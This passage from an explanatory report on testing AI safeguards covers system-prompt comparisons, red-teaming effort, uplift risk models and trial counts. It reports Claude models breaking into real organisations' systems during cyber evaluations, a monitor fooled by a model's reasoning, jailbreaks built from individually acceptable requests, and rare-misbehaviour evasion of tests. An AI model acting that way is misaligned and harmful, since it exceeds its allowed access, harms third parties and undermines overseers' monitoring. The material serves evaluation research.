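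If the developer changes the configuration after the test, it should rerun all the tests, not only the ones that prompted the change. An instruction that makes a model more cautious about self-harm might also make it refuse to discuss a novel in which a character dies by suicide.

Tests also change over time, which can make old scores misleading. Anthropic notes that its results for earlier models differ from those in previous system cards because it routinely updates its evaluations. When it revised an automated hacking test for Fable 5.1, it removed two tasks, added seven and upgraded a grader. It then reran the test on three older models, so all four were scored on the same tasks with the same grader.

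### Writing down the pass criterion first

A pass criterion defines what result will count as sufficient evidence that the mitigation meets its requirement. Writing it down before the test prevents the developer from changing it to fit the result. The criterion should also specify which test arm and which measure will determine whether the mitigation passes. A developer that can choose among ten measures afterwards will usually find one that improved.

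Developers have little outside guidance on where to set the threshold for passing a test. According to *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards against biological misuse are effective or how much stronger they should become as models improve.

Many developers compare a new model with the previous one. This can reveal a sudden decline but allows a gradual one. If a developer accepts every model that scores no more than two percentage points below its predecessor, five releases can lower the score by ten points without any model failing the test.

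### An example: safety instructions on claude.ai

Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 reports a comparison that follows part of this design. Anthropic tested the model through its API without a system prompt, and then with a near-final version of the system prompt for its consumer site, claude.ai. That prompt includes safety instructions. Anthropic's production classifiers and monitoring were off in both arms. The tests covered single messages and longer conversations with simulated users.

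| Measure | Without a system prompt | With the claude.ai system prompt | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless responses to single harmful requests | 94.67% (±0.73) | 99.53% (±0.08) | +4.86 |
| Refusals of single harmless requests | 0% | 0.34% (±0.06) | +0.34 |
| Child-safety conversations handled appropriately throughout | 84% (±6) | 100% | +16 |
| Suicide and self-harm conversations handled appropriately throughout | 60% (±14) | 94% (±7) | +34 |

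In the single-message test, the system prompt reduced the share of harmful responses from 5.33% to 0.47%, a drop of about 91%, but slightly increased unnecessary refusals. If 1,000 of a million requests on sensitive subjects were harmful, the system prompt would, at these rates, prevent about 49 harmful responses and cause about 3,400 unnecessary refusals. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how severe the harms are.

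Some of the harmful responses were borderline. Most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 without a system prompt came from questions about illegal drugs. In one case, Fable 5.1 declined to give a dose for injection but then explained how to inject more safely. Anthropic grades such answers strictly to see more kinds of possible failure, and it flagged many that discouraged drug use. Someone who thinks advice on safer injection saves lives could see part of the improvement as a loss.

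The self-harm result has the largest change and the widest margins. If the errors in the two arms are independent, the margin for the difference is √(14² + 7²), or about 16 points. The improvement is therefore 34 points, with a range of roughly 18 to 50. Chance is unlikely to explain the whole gain, but the size of the gain is very uncertain.

Assuming the errors are independent probably makes the margin too wide. If both arms used the same scenarios, the hard ones were probably hard in both, and some of the error would cancel out. With a correlation of 0.5 between the errors, the margin would be about 12 points. The calculation is also approximate, since adding 7 points to 94% gives more than 100%, which is impossible.

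Without a system prompt, Fable 5 scored 58% on the self-harm conversations and Mythos 5 scored 54%, although they are the same underlying model. The test is therefore noisy enough that a four-point difference means very little.

In child safety, the longer conversations revealed a weakness that single messages did not. The model already scored 99.90% on single harmful requests without the system prompt and 99.98% with it, so that test could show almost no improvement. In the longer conversations, Fable 5.1 sometimes accepted an academic or protective reason for a question and gave specific information about grooming tactics. Anthropic judges that this information is available in literature on protecting children and would not significantly help an abuser. The system prompt greatly reduced this behaviour. The score of 100% means Anthropic saw no failures in its sample, but the model could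 still fail occasionally.

#### What the comparison leaves open

The comparison measures the effect of the whole system prompt, so it cannot show which instructions produced the gain. Batalis describes the same problem in biology. If treated cells contain less of a protein than untreated cells, the treatment may have reduced the protein's production or sped up its breakdown, and finding out which takes another experiment.

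Anthropic reports that the wording on self-harm it added shortly before release partially solved the problem its experts had noticed, but it gives no separate figure for the effect of that wording. An additional test arm using the same prompt without that wording would have provided one. Anthropic also doesn't say whether the 94% was measured before or after the change. If it was measured afterwards, on the same scenarios that had revealed the problem, those scenarios were no longer held out.

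The result also does not measure the finished product's failure rate, because the production classifiers and monitoring were off. Those layers might catch some of the same failures as the system prompt, in which case the prompt would reduce the finished product's failures by less than the table suggests.

The comparison does not measure whether fewer people harm themselves, either. Even a perfect score would show only that the responses met the experts' rubric. The users were simulated, and a person in distress may write differently from a language model playing one. Fable 5.1 may also have recognised some conversations as tests.

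Anthropic states no pass criterion in the card's sections on harmful requests, child safety and mental health, so readers can't tell what result would have delayed the release. It mainly compares the results with those of earlier models, using words such as "mixed" and "comparable".

On claude.ai, Fable 5.1 scored 94% for self-harm, with a margin of error extending down to 87%, while Fable 5 scored 100%. Fable 5.1 would pass if the criterion were a score of at least 90%. It would fail if the lower end of the margin of error had to be at least 90%, or if the model had to score at least as well as Fable 5. All three criteria are reasonable, so a developer that chose among them after the test could justify either passing or failing the model.

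### The unprotected arm can cause harm

To find out what a safeguard contributes, evaluators have to run the model without it, which is dangerous if the model can carry out cyberattacks. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident in July 2026, Anthropic searched its own records for similar cases.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that, across 141,006 test runs, three Claude models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. Claude Opus 4.7 obtained passwords and other credentials from one company and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 real systems downloaded and ran, and then got into the systems of a security company. An internal research model broke into another company's application and stopped when it concluded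 that the target was real. Anthropic managed to contact two of the organisations before publishing the report, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

The models had their usual safety training, but the classifiers and monitoring that protect released models were off. The models were told they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that ran the test environment. Neither company noticed. The evaluators had not checked the environment's isolation or the logs carefully enough.

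Anthropic revised this account in September. Its first search had missed some transcripts, which showed that a fourth incident had occurred in January 2026 with an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other cases of similar severity. Anthropic also withdrew its initial view that the incidents were mainly operational failures. It now attributes them partly to biased reasoning and to recklessness, meaning a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when doing so could cause harm.

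The new analysis used a form of controlled comparison in which Anthropic restarted the models from chosen points in the recorded runs and changed part of the evidence they saw. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when the evidence suggested that the attack was unauthorised. Stronger evidence that the environment was real did not meaningfully change Mythos 5's behaviour until that evidence was unambiguous. The research model, whose decision to stop had looked encouraging in July, continued its attack in most of the reruns. Its original restraint may have been luck, which Anthropic could not have known from a single run.

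Anthropic's pre-release tests had not revealed the risk of misbehaviour this severe. They had never included a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether it was real. Anthropic has since built one, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated, so it is unclear how they would behave in a real one.

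Anthropic also used the incidents to test several safeguards separately. Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers would have blocked all three incidents disclosed in July. The classifiers that screen the actions of Anthropic's coding agent in "auto mode" would have blocked two. A monitor that looks for sabotage and recklessness in a model's written reasoning would have missed Mythos 5, because that reasoning led the monitor to classify the situation as having no real stakes. These results are unusually valuable because they come from real failures rather than cases designed for testing. But a recorded attack can't show how a live model might change course after a classifier blocks it.

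Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on July 23, the day it found signs of the problem. Reuters reported on August 31 that Anthropic had resumed external testing after a pause of several weeks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes changes to containment and monitoring and new practices for outside evaluators. These evaluators must now meet set requirements before running an unreleased model without its cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic also moved 150 product engineers to work mainly on security, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, agreed to investigate the incidents independently, with access to transcripts and staff.

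The simplest remedy would be to disconnect every unprotected model from the internet and tell it exactly which systems it may attack, but both steps change what the test measures. Anthropic thinks clear instructions about scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet in the July cases, and in AISI's hacking test, GPT-6 Astra almost stopped attacking outside targets once the scope was explicit. But a developer that always gives clear instructions will not find out what its model does when a customer's instructions are vague. It can test vague instructions more safely in a sealed environment, but the test will be less realistic. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access in the July test in which Mythos 5 approached a real software maintainer.

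## Testing safeguards against deliberate attack

Comparing a model with and without a mitigation works well for users who ask once and accept the answer. Someone who wants to misuse the model will change a refused request and try again. To test a safeguard against such a person, evaluators have to estimate how much work it takes to get past it.

### What a refusal rate leaves out

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the model, reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's system card gives 95% confidence intervals of 88.4–94.4% and 53.9–64.1%, so chance can't explain the improvement. But the prompts come from the fixed jailbreak set described earlier, so the 91.5% measures only how well the model resists attacks designed for older models, without the help of OpenAI's production safeguards.

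The rate is also an average over prompts, but an attacker can choose the prompts that work. Suppose a fixed set contains 400 jailbreak prompts and a safeguard stops 91.5% of them, so 34 get through. Those 34 might have nothing in common and each give an attacker one harmful answer, or they might all be versions of a single jailbreak that works on any harmful request. The safeguard scores 91.5% in both cases, even though an attacker can get far more harmful answers in the second.

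A fixed set also can't show how quickly attackers improve as they learn what fails.

OpenAI's second jailbreak test is closer to a real attack. Automated attackers react to the model's answers and change strategy over several turns. For a budget of n attempts, the model succeeds only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all n, so its success rate falls as the budget grows. Gray Swan, a firm that develops automated attack tools, also reported its prompt injection results by number of attempts. With 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated chance of at least one successful attack was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, these attempts came from a fixed collection of 1,810 attacks, so the results account for repeated attempts but not for attackers who learn from earlier ones.

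Fixed sets are still useful for checking that old jailbreaks still fail and that a safeguard hasn't become too strict. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that Astra with safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests it was meant to refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but allowed 95.3% of harmless requests, down from 99%. Red-teaming usually doesn't measure how often stricter safeguards block ordinary users' harmless requests.

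### Effort as the measure

OpenAI considers it likely that some universal jailbreaks exist for any model based on deep learning, the technique behind all current chatbots. If so, testing whether a safeguard can be broken would give the same result for every product. OpenAI says it wants attackers to need "considerable time and effort" to find one, and evaluators can measure both.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes plotting, for each red-teamer, the number of harmful requests from a prepared set that they have got the model to fulfil against the time they have spent evading the safeguards. Graders score each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected model's answer), so a half-useful answer counts as half a request. A curve that stays nearly flat means that every answer takes fresh work, while a sudden steep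 rise means that the red-teamer has probably found a method that works on many requests.

Red-teaming hours are hard to interpret without knowing the tester's skill. A specialist may do in ten hours what would take a beginner months, so Clymer and colleagues want red-teamers who are more competent on average than the attackers they represent. The test then underestimates how long real attackers would need, which is the safer error. This no longer holds once someone posts a working jailbreak online, because a beginner can copy it in minutes.

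For automated attackers, the number of attempts or the amount of computing is more informative than hours, because a developer can run thousands of copies of an attacker at once. OpenAI estimates that one part of its automated red-teaming of Astra used the equivalent of 200,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's A100 chip. This includes only the computing Astra used to respond, not the computing the attackers used.

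A jailbreak's breadth, the range of harmful requests it unlocks, matters as much as the effort of finding it. Testers at UK AISI took about six hours to find a way past the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to Digital Today. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that this jailbreak worked on all the malicious cybersecurity queries OpenAI had provided. A jailbreak that took six hours to find but worked on only one query would be much less useful to an attacker, who would have to start again for the next one.

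### Who does the attacking

Internal red teams can see more of a system than outside testers can. At OpenAI, much of the internal red-teaming used Astra's chain of thought and the company's internal safeguard policies, which helped the testers understand why an attack had failed. They found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop software attacks, and OpenAI then added mitigations. Four outside firms found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, even though they could see which stage of the safeguards had blocked them. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI does not state whether the internally found jailbreaks would have met those criteria, or whether the firms tested before or after it added the mitigations. Still, it is a reason not to treat outside testers' failure to find a jailbreak as proof that none exists.

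Employees also have a reason not to search thoroughly for flaws. Clymer and colleagues point out that a red-teamer who owns shares in the developer may not want to delay a release.

Tests with automated attackers are the easiest to repeat. A developer can run the same attacker with the same budget against several models, which makes comparisons fairer. However, an automated attacker mostly finds attacks that its training and instructions lead it to try. Anthropic trained Fable 5.1's cybersecurity classifiers partly on attacks from its own automated red-teamers, so the classifiers may resist attackers of that kind better than human ones. A test with a fixed budget also gets harder as the attacking model improves, so a safeguard's score can fall even if the safeguard hasn't changed.

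Contracted testers bring human ingenuity, and OpenAI values firms that have tested several of its models because they already know its policies and systems. But the developer pays them, and testers on a flat wage have little to gain from searching for difficult attacks. Clymer and colleagues suggest adding a bonus for getting past the safeguards. They also suggest removing contractors who do much worse than the others, because bored testers stop looking for new attacks.

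Government testers don't depend on the developer for their income, which makes it easier for them to publish an unwelcome result such as the GPT-5.5 jailbreak. They do depend on the developer for access, and in the GPT-5.5 test they also used its list of queries. UK AISI's red-teaming of OpenAI's biological safeguards continues beyond any single launch, according to OpenAI. Ongoing testing can find weaknesses that appear when the company changes its safeguards between releases.

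Public bounties, which pay anyone who breaks the safeguards, attract the widest range of people and approaches. But the organiser sees only the successful submissions, not the hours spent by everyone who gave up, so the effort per break is hard to calculate. The price of a jailbreak can provide some of the missing information. In the safety case of Clymer and colleagues, the developer also buys jailbreaks on black markets when the price falls below what a novice, defined as someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, might pay. If a working jailbreak costs $500, a novice can buy it, however many hours the red team needed to find one.

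### The attacks on Claude Fable 5.1

Anthropic tested Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards with an automated attacker of its own and with three outside firms. The results in Anthropic's system card are:

| Tester | Effort | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Up to 400 calls to the model, with eight runs per model | About as robust as Fable 5 |
| Trajectory Labs | About 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests | 11 candidate breaks, but no complete attack from Fable 5.1 alone and no universal jailbreak |
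| 10a Labs | More than 6,700 automated and manual prompts | No output that an attacker could turn into a weapon |
| Gray Swan's automated attacker, questions | 100 harmful and 100 dual-use queries | Useful information for two dual-use queries and no harmful ones |
| Gray Swan's automated attacker, code | 24 files, each with a known flaw | Flaws identified, which Anthropic's policy permits, but no working attacks |

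(A dual-use query is one whose answer could serve either attackers or defenders.)

Anthropic's automated attacker is a helpful-only model that plays the part of a human red-teamer. It works in a sealed environment towards a concrete goal, such as completing a ransomware attack on an invented victim. When the safeguards block it, the attacker is notified and can return to an earlier point to try something else. A program checks whether the attacker has achieved the goal, so the result depends much less on a language model's judgement than most safety scores do.

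Anthropic summarises the result of this test only by comparison, calling Fable 5.1 "comparably robust" to Fable 5. That is reassuring only if Fable 5 was robust enough, and its safeguards had come into dispute in June. With eight runs per model, the test could also miss a modest decline in robustness.

The outside firms' efforts are hard to add up because the card reports them in different units. It gives no hours for 10a Labs, whose 6,700 prompts could be a few days of automated testing or months of careful work. Trajectory Labs sent about 88 requests an hour, so it probably automated some of its work.

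Trajectory Labs' 74 hours amount to less than two full working weeks. Clymer and colleagues count a misuse attempt as serious only if a person spends more than two weeks on it. A single serious attacker could therefore spend more time than Trajectory Labs did, although much of it would go on tasks other than getting past safeguards. Thousands of less patient people could also try for an hour each after release.

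Anthropic concludes that jailbreaking the safeguards is "extremely difficult, though not impossible". The tests support only the narrower claim that these testers, working on these tasks with this much effort, did not get a complete attack out of Fable 5.1 alone. They provide little evidence about what a more skilled team could do in six months. The narrower claim also depends on what Anthropic decided to count as a break.

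### Which breaks count

Trajectory Labs reported 11 candidate breaks across four tasks. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and decided that its policy permitted what Fable 5.1 did in all 11. In one, the model had found and repaired a flaw. In the other ten, each of the testers' piecemeal requests was acceptable as defensive or educational work. Six of these ten produced no working attack, and the other four are the ones that succeeded with a weaker model's help.

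The count is therefore zero if Fable 5.1 has to produce the whole attack, four if it only has to contribute to one that works, and 11 if the count is based on the testers' own reports.

There is a good case for Anthropic's rule. The safeguards did block requests that stated the objective, and Fable 5.1 was never shown the target or the overall plan. If every contribution to an attack counted as a break, a safeguard could pass only by blocking a lot of ordinary programming requests. The successful sessions also took a lot of manual work, and each approach applied only to its own task.

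But an attack can succeed even if each request was acceptable. OpenAI's threat model for Astra explicitly covers users who combine individually permissible steps across sessions, accounts and tools. Under that threat model, the four sessions reveal a weakness even if every classifier decision was correct. A safeguard that judges one conversation at a time may be unable to fix it, and the developer would then need monitoring that connects conversations.

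Anthropic's strongest defence is that it expects weaker models would do about as well alone, but this is untested. The tasks may favour that conclusion because they all involve publicly documented flaws, one of them well known since 2021, and an attacker can find a lot of help with such flaws elsewhere. Fable 5.1's help might matter more for a flaw that nobody has described.

Anthropic made this judgement itself, and the card does not report whether Trajectory Labs agreed. The result would have been more convincing if an outside judge had applied a rule that Anthropic had fixed before the test.

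OpenAI applies two tests to jailbreaks of Astra. A jailbreak must first get the model to do things that the policy prohibits. OpenAI then uses a benchmark of software attacks to check how much ability the model loses while jailbroken. The second test is sensible because some jailbreaks leave a model too impaired to be useful, but it also makes "no jailbreaks that met these criteria" a weaker claim than "no jailbreaks".

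### From hours to a risk estimate

A developer can't decide whether to release a model from a test result alone, even an undisputed one such as 700 hours to get the answers an attacker needs. The developer also needs what UK AISI describes as a way to set thresholds on measurements of safeguards for a given level of risk. The safety case by Clymer and colleagues provides one, using the example of a hypothetical developer whose model could help novices cause large-scale harm if it had no safeguards.

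The developer first measures how much effort an attacker needs to get past each layer. It tests refusal training and the classifiers together in a "main evaluation", because their failures can overlap. It tests account bans separately, because red-teamers who kept losing their accounts would spend less time looking for jailbreaks and the results would become erratic. In the main evaluation, the developer tells red-teamers when it would have banned them, but doesn't ban them. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account despite identity checks. Experts adjust this figure for illegal methods that the testers can't use.

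Some layers behave differently in a short test than in real use. The hypothetical developer updates its model and classifiers every 24 hours to block newly discovered jailbreaks. A red-teamer with a universal jailbreak could collect every answer before the first update, but a real attacker can use only a few answers a day because the rest of the project takes time. The test therefore applies an update every 24 hours or after every three successful answers, whichever comes first.

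To combine the layers, the developer adds the time lost to bans to each red-teamer's curve. Adding is reasonable because a banned attacker has to get a new account before continuing. The developer then extends the curves to cover longer attacks than the red team had time for.

The combined delay goes into what the paper calls an uplift model. The expected damage per year is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

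where a is the number of attempts per year, D is the damage if one succeeds, f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to work, and p(t) is the chance of success after working for a time t. The developer calculates R for a world without the assistant and for a world with the protected assistant. The difference is the risk that the release adds.

Safeguards enter the formula by making everything take longer. Suppose an attacker needs r answers, would get Q per month from the unprotected model, and has to spend an extra time E(r) on getting past the safeguards. Then

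p_protected(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)

In other words, the attacker reaches the same chance of success, but later. Some will have given up by then.

Finally, the developer compares the estimated added risk with a limit it set in advance, and releases the model only if the estimate is below that limit.

### An example with invented numbers

All the figures in this example are invented, and the example simplifies the model by assuming that an attacker cannot succeed until the preparatory work is complete.

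- Each year, 20 people start a serious attempt. Of those who complete the work, 5% succeed, and each success kills 1,000 people.
- Half of the remaining attackers give up every two months.
- The work takes 20 months without an AI assistant and eight months with an unprotected one.
- The attacker needs 40 harmful answers. The red team takes an average of 12 hours to get each one, or 480 hours in total.
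- An attacker loses eight accounts along the way and needs 30 hours to replace each, which adds 240 hours.
- Attackers work 120 hours a month, so the 720 hours of delay amount to six months.
- The developer's limit is ten added deaths a year.

If all 20 attackers completed the work, the expected toll would be 20 × 5% × 1,000, or 1,000 deaths a year. If the preparation takes m months, the share of attackers still working at the end is (1/2)^(m/2), so the expected toll is 1,000 × (1/2)^(m/2) deaths a year.

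| Situation | Months needed | Share still working | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 20 | 0.10% | 1.0 |
| Unprotected assistant | 8 | 6.25% | 62.5 |
| Protected assistant | 14 | 0.78% | 7.8 |

The protected assistant adds about 6.8 deaths a year, so it passes. To keep added deaths within the limit, the safeguards have to take up at least about 600 hours of an attacker's time. The developer can use this figure as a pass criterion for the red-teaming.

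The next table changes one assumption at a time by a factor of two, always in the dangerous direction.

| Changed assumption | Added deaths a year |
|---|---|
| None | 6.8 |
| Replacing an account takes 15 hours | 10.1 |
| 40 people a year make an attempt | 13.7 |
| Each harmful answer takes six hours | 14.6 |
| The work takes four months with the unprotected model | 30.3 |
| Half of the attackers give up every four months | 57.1 |

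Every change puts the product over the limit, but the attackers' persistence has by far the largest effect. Doubling it raises the added toll more than eightfold, because more attackers are still trying after each month of the delay. The safeguards would then have to take attackers about 1,250 hours to get past to keep the added toll within the limit.

Red-teaming can't measure how persistent attackers are. In the safety case, it supplies only the estimate of how long the safeguards delay them. The estimates of persistence, the number of attempts and the damage per success all come from surveying experts on the threat. A developer could therefore double its red-teaming budget and still be just as unsure about persistence, the assumption that matters most.

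An average delay can also hide risk. Suppose the safeguards delay half of the attackers by two months and the other half by ten. The average delay is still six months, but the added deaths rise from 6.8 to 15.6 a year, because nearly all the successful attackers come from the group delayed by two months. This is a good reason to keep a separate curve for each red-teamer, as Clymer and colleagues do.

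The breadth of a jailbreak can change the result just as much. If one jailbreak that took six hours to find unlocked all 40 answers, the 480 hours would fall to six. Even if bans still took up 240 hours, the assistant would add about 30 deaths a year.

A null result, meaning a test in which nobody breaks the safeguards, is especially hard to enter into the model. Suppose the red team stops after 74 hours without getting a harmful answer. The developer then knows that the first answer takes these testers more than 74 hours. If that first success would unlock everything, the result guarantees a delay of only 74 hours, and the added toll could be as high as about 50 deaths a year, leaving bans aside. If each of the 40 answers would take another 74 hours, the total would be 2,960 hours. Attackers would finish sooner without the assistant, so it would add no deaths. The null result is compatible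 with both cases, so the developer needs other evidence about breadth before it can claim that the product meets the limit.

Clymer and colleagues call their uplift model a toy with highly uncertain parameters and acknowledge that some of its assumptions are false. For example, they assume that a fixed number of people make an attempt each year, but more people might try if a capable assistant were available. A developer can compensate by choosing pessimistic values, but if it does so for every parameter, it may restrict products that are safe enough, and people may stop taking its warnings seriously.

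The model is still useful for finding the source of a disagreement. If two people dispute whether 74 hours of testing is enough, they can use it to find out whether they disagree about the testers, about breadth or about how soon attackers give up.

### Measuring again after release

The estimate can become outdated as soon as the product is public, because many more people can then look for jailbreaks and share them. Clymer and colleagues therefore have the red team continue after release. The team may spend months on one approach, search the internet for jailbreaks and buy them from sources a novice could use. The developer feeds each new result into the uplift model. If the forecast risk approaches the limit, the developer has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access.

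To check whether a month is quick enough, the paper simulates the worst case, in which a universal jailbreak suddenly makes the safeguards useless. Risk rises gradually because attackers still need time to finish their work. With the paper's example settings, the risk takes three months to cross the limit, so a developer that responds within one month stays below it.

Safeguards also have to be measured again for each new model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), dated November 9, announced a successor to the product that Trajectory Labs attacked, ten weeks after that product's system card came out.

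The one-month response works only for harms that take a long time to prepare. Clymer and colleagues warn that it would be too slow if a jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within days, and they leave such threats as an open problem. Cyberattacks may be one of these threats. OpenAI reports that, in a supervised test, Astra took less than 12 hours to find unknown flaws in a hardened operating system and build a working attack on it. For a model with that ability, most of the protection has to come from making the first jailbreak hard to find, because there may be little time to respond afterwards.

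## How many trials a pass requires

Red-teaming measures how much work it takes to break a safeguard. Most other mitigation tests count failures, and developers hope to find none. In one test reported in Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Gray Swan's automated attacker tried to hijack the model through prompt injection in 40 coding scenarios, with 200 attempts in each. A classifier redirected most of the requests to an older model, but Fable 5.1 answered 369 itself, and none of those attacks succeeded. Even with no failures, this result shows at best that the true failure rate is below about 0.8%, with 95% confidence.

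### The zero-failure rule

Suppose a mitigation fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent. It gets through one trial without failing with probability 1 − p, and through n trials with probability (1 − p)^n. If p is 1%, a test with 100 trials finds no failures 37% of the time. A developer that accepted any clean result would therefore have a 37% chance of a false pass. To reduce that chance to 5%, it has to choose n so that (1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05. Taking logarithms gives:

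n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

When p, the rate to rule out, is small, the number of trials required is about 3/p, which statisticians call the rule of three. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) credits the rule to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand and applies it to AI safety tests. The choice of p should depend on how severe the harm is.

If the test finds a failure, the developer needs more trials to rule out the same rate:

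| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | With one failure | With two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 47,437 | 62,956 |
| 1 in 1 million | about 3.0 million | about 4.7 million | about 6.3 million |

The developer has to choose a row and a column before the test. Suppose it instead plans 299 trials, extends the test to 473 if it sees a failure, and extends it again to 628 if it sees a second. A mitigation that fails in 1% of trials would have about a 5% chance of passing a test fixed at any one of those lengths, but it has about a 9% chance of passing when the developer can extend the test this way.

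"95% confidence" means that a mitigation with a failure rate of p or higher would pass at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that a mitigation that has passed is 95% likely to be adequate. If a developer tests 100 mitigations, of which 90 fail 1% of the time and ten never fail, a test with 299 trials will pass all ten good ones and four or five of the others, so nearly a third of the mitigations that pass will be inadequate.

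The rule also shows what existing tests can establish. Kaur calculates that a run with no failures on AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, rules out failure rates above 0.57%, or about 1 in 174. But a model that fails once in 10,000 requests would still pass all 520 95% of the time. Anthropic's guidance on wellbeing evaluations suggests at least 100 distinct items for complex conversations and 1,000 for single messages. With no failures, tests of those sizes rule out failure rates above about 3% and 0.3%.

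Readers can only do this calculation if they know the number of trials. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that a 0% failure rate reported without a denominator or a rounding rule may not mean there were no failures. The usual formula for a margin of error does not help, because it gives zero when there are no failures. For example, Fable 5.1's score of 100% on child-safety conversations appears in the system card without a margin. If it came from 100 independent conversations, the failure rate could still be 3%.

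### Related items count for less

The rule assumes that each trial provides new information. Anthropic's test of influence operations has 16 scenarios with ten conversations each, and a model that handles one conversation well will probably handle others from the same scenario well too. A standard correction estimates how many independent conversations would be as informative:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

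Here, n is the total number of conversations, m is the number per scenario, and ρ is the correlation between results from the same scenario. If ρ is 0.5, the 160 conversations carry the information of 160 / 5.5, or about 29 independent ones. A clean result would then rule out only failure rates above roughly 10%, compared with 1.9% for 160 independent conversations. (Kaur cautions that using this number in the zero-failure rule is only an approximation.)

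Running more conversations from the same scenarios barely helps. With 1,000 conversations in each of the 16 scenarios, the effective number would rise only from 29 to 32. Writing 160 different scenarios and using each once would raise it to 160, if the scenarios are unrelated.

Developers also need to state whether they are counting prompts or responses. Kaur's example is the model card for Claude 2, an older Anthropic model. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported that the model had given a response worse than a refusal in four cases. That is 1.2% of prompts, but the risk to users depends on the share of responses that are harmful, and a reader cannot tell how many of the 1,640 responses were.

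A similar problem arises when a developer tests its layers of defence separately. If two layers each pass 299 trials without a failure, the developer cannot multiply the two 1% bounds on their failure rates, because the layers may fail together. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) describes a bound on the joint failure rate that holds however dependent the layers are. For these two layers, the bound is about 0.5%, which is no better than 598 clean trials on the complete product would give.

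### Repeated tests, retries and large numbers of users

A developer that tests many versions of a mitigation has many chances of a false pass. Suppose it builds ten inadequate versions and tests each on separate items, with a 5% chance of a false pass each time. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^10, or 40%. To bring the overall chance back to about 5%, the developer can require 528 clean trials from each version instead of 299. It usually takes fewer trials to keep the 299-trial test and repeat it, with new items, for only the versions that pass. An inadequate version then passes both tests 0.25% of the time, so the chance that any of the ten does is about 2.5%.

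A pass also requires more trials if users can retry. If a safeguard fails on 1% of independent tries, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. To keep that probability below 5%, the failure rate per try has to be below about 1 in 1,950. Showing this takes 5,841 trials without a failure, almost 20 times as many as showing that the rate is below 1%.

Retries make real models much more likely to give at least one harmful answer. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. Llama-3.1-8B's single default answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but at least one of 10,000 sampled answers was harmful for 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the most resistant of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

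However, the formula for independent attempts can exaggerate the effect of repeated attempts when some requests are much more vulnerable than others. In Gray Swan's coding test, 9.26% of attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded. If every attempt had the same chance of success, 200 attempts per scenario would almost certainly have broken all 40 scenarios, but nine were never broken. With Anthropic's detectors for injected instructions switched on, 2.05% of attempts succeeded. The formula predicts that 39 scenarios would break, but only 18 did.

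The opposite mistake is to judge a model only by the attack success rate per attempt. Without the detectors, 2.68% of attempts against Claude Opus 5 succeeded, less than a third of Fable 5.1's rate, but at least one attempt succeeded in 27 scenarios, compared with 31 for Fable 5.1. The two products would be almost equally vulnerable to an attacker with 200 attempts. A pass criterion for a safeguard therefore has to specify how many attempts the attacker gets.

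Even if no user tries twice, a low failure rate will produce many failures in a product with many users. Suppose a mitigation goes through 29,956 trials without a failure, and users send ten million relevant requests each month. The test can rule out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 or higher, but a rate just below that would still produce almost 1,000 failures a month. Ruling out a rate that would produce even one failure a month takes about 30 million trials without a failure.

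A model could in principle exploit this difference in scale by misbehaving too rarely for a test to notice. If it misbehaved once in a million requests, a test with 10,000 trials would miss it 99% of the time. Anthropic checked whether its models could act this selectively by telling them to take a harmless action, such as naming a variable "foo", 1% of the time. When Mythos 5.1 had to find its own source of randomness, it never took the action in 4,000 samples, although following the instruction would have produced about 40 cases. Anthropic does not find this error reassuring in itself, because a model that acts even more rarely than it intends is harder to catch. More reassuringly, none of the models worked out how to act at the requested rate without being given a random value or a procedure.

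### A test can be too strict

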